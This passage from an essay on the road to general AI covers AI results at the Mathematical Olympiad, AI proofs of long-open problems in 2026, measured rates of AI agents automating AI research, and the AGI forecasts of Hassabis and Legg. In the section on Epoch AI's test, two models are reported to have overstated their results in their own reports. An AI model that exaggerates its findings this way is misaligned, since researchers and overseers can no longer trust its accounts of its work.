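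Their argument for many goals is convincing, but it does not exclude AGI as one of them. In 2005 it would have supported Nilsson's call for more work on general systems, but by 2025 the richest companies in the field were all pursuing AGI, so it supported moving money and computers away from that goal.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature. He calls a system narrow if people have to change it whenever its circumstances change, which makes even a language model narrow. He argues that most of the unsolved problems, such as learning new things without forgetting old ones, are failures to adapt without human help, and that researchers can measure progress on adaptation, for example by counting the settings that people still have to choose. Anyone who aims straight at AGI, he says, must either solve these problems along the way, which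 would go faster if they worked on them openly, or hope that scale will make solving them unnecessary.

The last step offers no evidence that naming a problem separately leads to a quicker solution, which is the claim it needs to prove. Kriuk's proposed measure is also odd, because a model could settle a famous mathematical conjecture without counting as progress if people still chose its training settings.

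### The Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics allows an unusually direct comparison between specialised and general systems. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, each competitor has nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind ran two specialised programs on that year's problems. The main one, AlphaProof, wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It proposed steps, learned from the ones that led to complete proofs, and practised on large numbers of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. AlphaZero used the same kind of reinforcement learning for chess, with a win in place of a proof. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The other program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem.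 Together they earned 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

But people had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. It also worked only on proofs.

In July 2025, four months after the AAAI report, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the Olympiad's six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both were general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limits. The official graders marked Gemini's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

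The scores exaggerate the improvement, because most of the 2025 problems seem to have been easier. A student needed 35 points for gold that year, up from 29 in 2024. Comparing systems on the same problems is fairer, and Aristotle, a specialised prover from the start-up Harmonic, also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs that Lean could check. General models had therefore caught up with specialised ones but had not clearly overtaken them. Google had also given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general advice about Olympiad problems, although a student would get at least as much help.

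The general models' main advantage was that nobody had to reshape the problems to suit them. McCarthy had made a similar point to Lighthill about aircraft, contrasting a prepared runway with an unmarked dirt strip. The result also counts against the view that human-level reasoning must be at least half symbolic, since these models reached gold without a proof checker. But it covers only one kind of reasoning, and nobody has a good way to measure how much of a system is symbolic.

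### Open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Retraction Watch reports that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these problems, none of which had been solved before.

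In *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. That leaves about 400 papers for people to read. At one paper a week, a single mathematician would need nearly eight years to check them all, so checking results may now limit mathematics more than finding them does.

Larger results followed in November, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof by one of its models the same month. The proof concerns multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers on which neural networks depend. It shows that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables takes about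 n^2.25 steps. When n doubles, the method taught in schools takes eight times as many steps, while the new one takes about 4.8 times as many. This contradicted the expectation of many researchers that the best possible figure would be four times.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, in papers dated 4 December. The model constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere by continuous stretching but not smoothly, and it proved the main result in Lean.

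*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) found that in the previous six months, people and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

These results weaken the doubts of 2025, at least about reasoning. AAAI's panel had observed that language models reason plausibly but without guarantees, and many of the new proofs come with the guarantees it wanted. Whether the 76% were wrong is harder to judge, because they were asked about scaling current approaches, and the models of 2026 may have improved as much through better training as through size. But some of that training was already a current approach in March 2025, since the panel's own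 chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's work on using reinforcement learning to make a language model reason.

The proofs also fall far short of showing that AGI has arrived. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof millions of times, quickly and consistently. Nobody can check in the same way whether a manager handled a quarrel between two employees well. A model can be superhuman at proofs and still fall below the median person at something else. By the standard that Burnell and colleagues proposed, there would then be real work it can't do.

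For the same reason, the proofs don't show whether aiming at general intelligence was the best way to get them. OpenAI was pursuing AGI, and no equally well-funded laboratory spent as long building a system only for mathematics. AlphaProof's early success suggests such a laboratory might have done well.

### AI research as a test

Research on AI itself is a harder test, because it requires programming, mathematics and judgement about which ideas are worth trying. It also matters for safety, since Amodei argues for slowing down largely because of AI doing more of the work of building its successors.

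In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, and people usually give an assistant jobs they think it can do, so the success rate across all the company's work could be lower.

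An agent is much less likely to complete a long project than a single task. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and one failure ruins it. With a 46% chance of success on each task, an agent working alone would finish about 2% of these projects. At March's rate, which was half as high, it would have finished 0.06%, so doubling the success rate on single tasks makes finishing the project 32 times as likely. A person who checks each step and repairs the failures can get useful work out of agents long before the agents can manage alone.

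In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something by asking two of them to find a better training method. People had recently found one that the models had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their reports, a kind of bad science that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute to people.

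This is a single problem, and newer models have since done better on it but have not fully solved it. Those models had already been exposed to the human method, so their improvement is little evidence of whether they can invent methods themselves. Any published discovery soon enters the training data of later models, so researchers testing originality must keep finding discoveries that are not in that data.

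Models that could settle mathematical questions left open for decades, or close relatives of those models, still failed more than half of the research tasks that a person would finish in an afternoon. These failures fit the AAAI respondents' doubts better than the proofs do. They also give some reassurance about runaway self-improvement, but that reassurance will not last long if the success rate keeps doubling about every seven months.

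### Forecasts at the end of 2026

DeepMind's founders nevertheless expected AGI soon. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Hassabis expected it within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." On 25 November, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Even after the events of 2026, this was only modestly above his long-standing 50%.

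The two men were forecasting different things. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the most gifted. He has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

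This test would avoid the difficulty that Epoch AI ran into, because the answer could not be in the model's training data. But it might be unfair, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and a model could fail simply because it had too little training data. The test is also so hard that almost nobody alive in 1911 would have passed it. A machine could therefore do most people's jobs for years without meeting Hassabis's standard.

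Both forecasts could therefore be right, with Minimal AGI in 2027 and the fuller kind a year or two later. Both men lead AGI work at a company that benefits when people think AGI is close, although Legg held much the same view long before it was popular. His forecast runs to the end of 2027. By then it should be clear what machines can do, but people may still disagree about what a typical person can do, and so about whether he was right.
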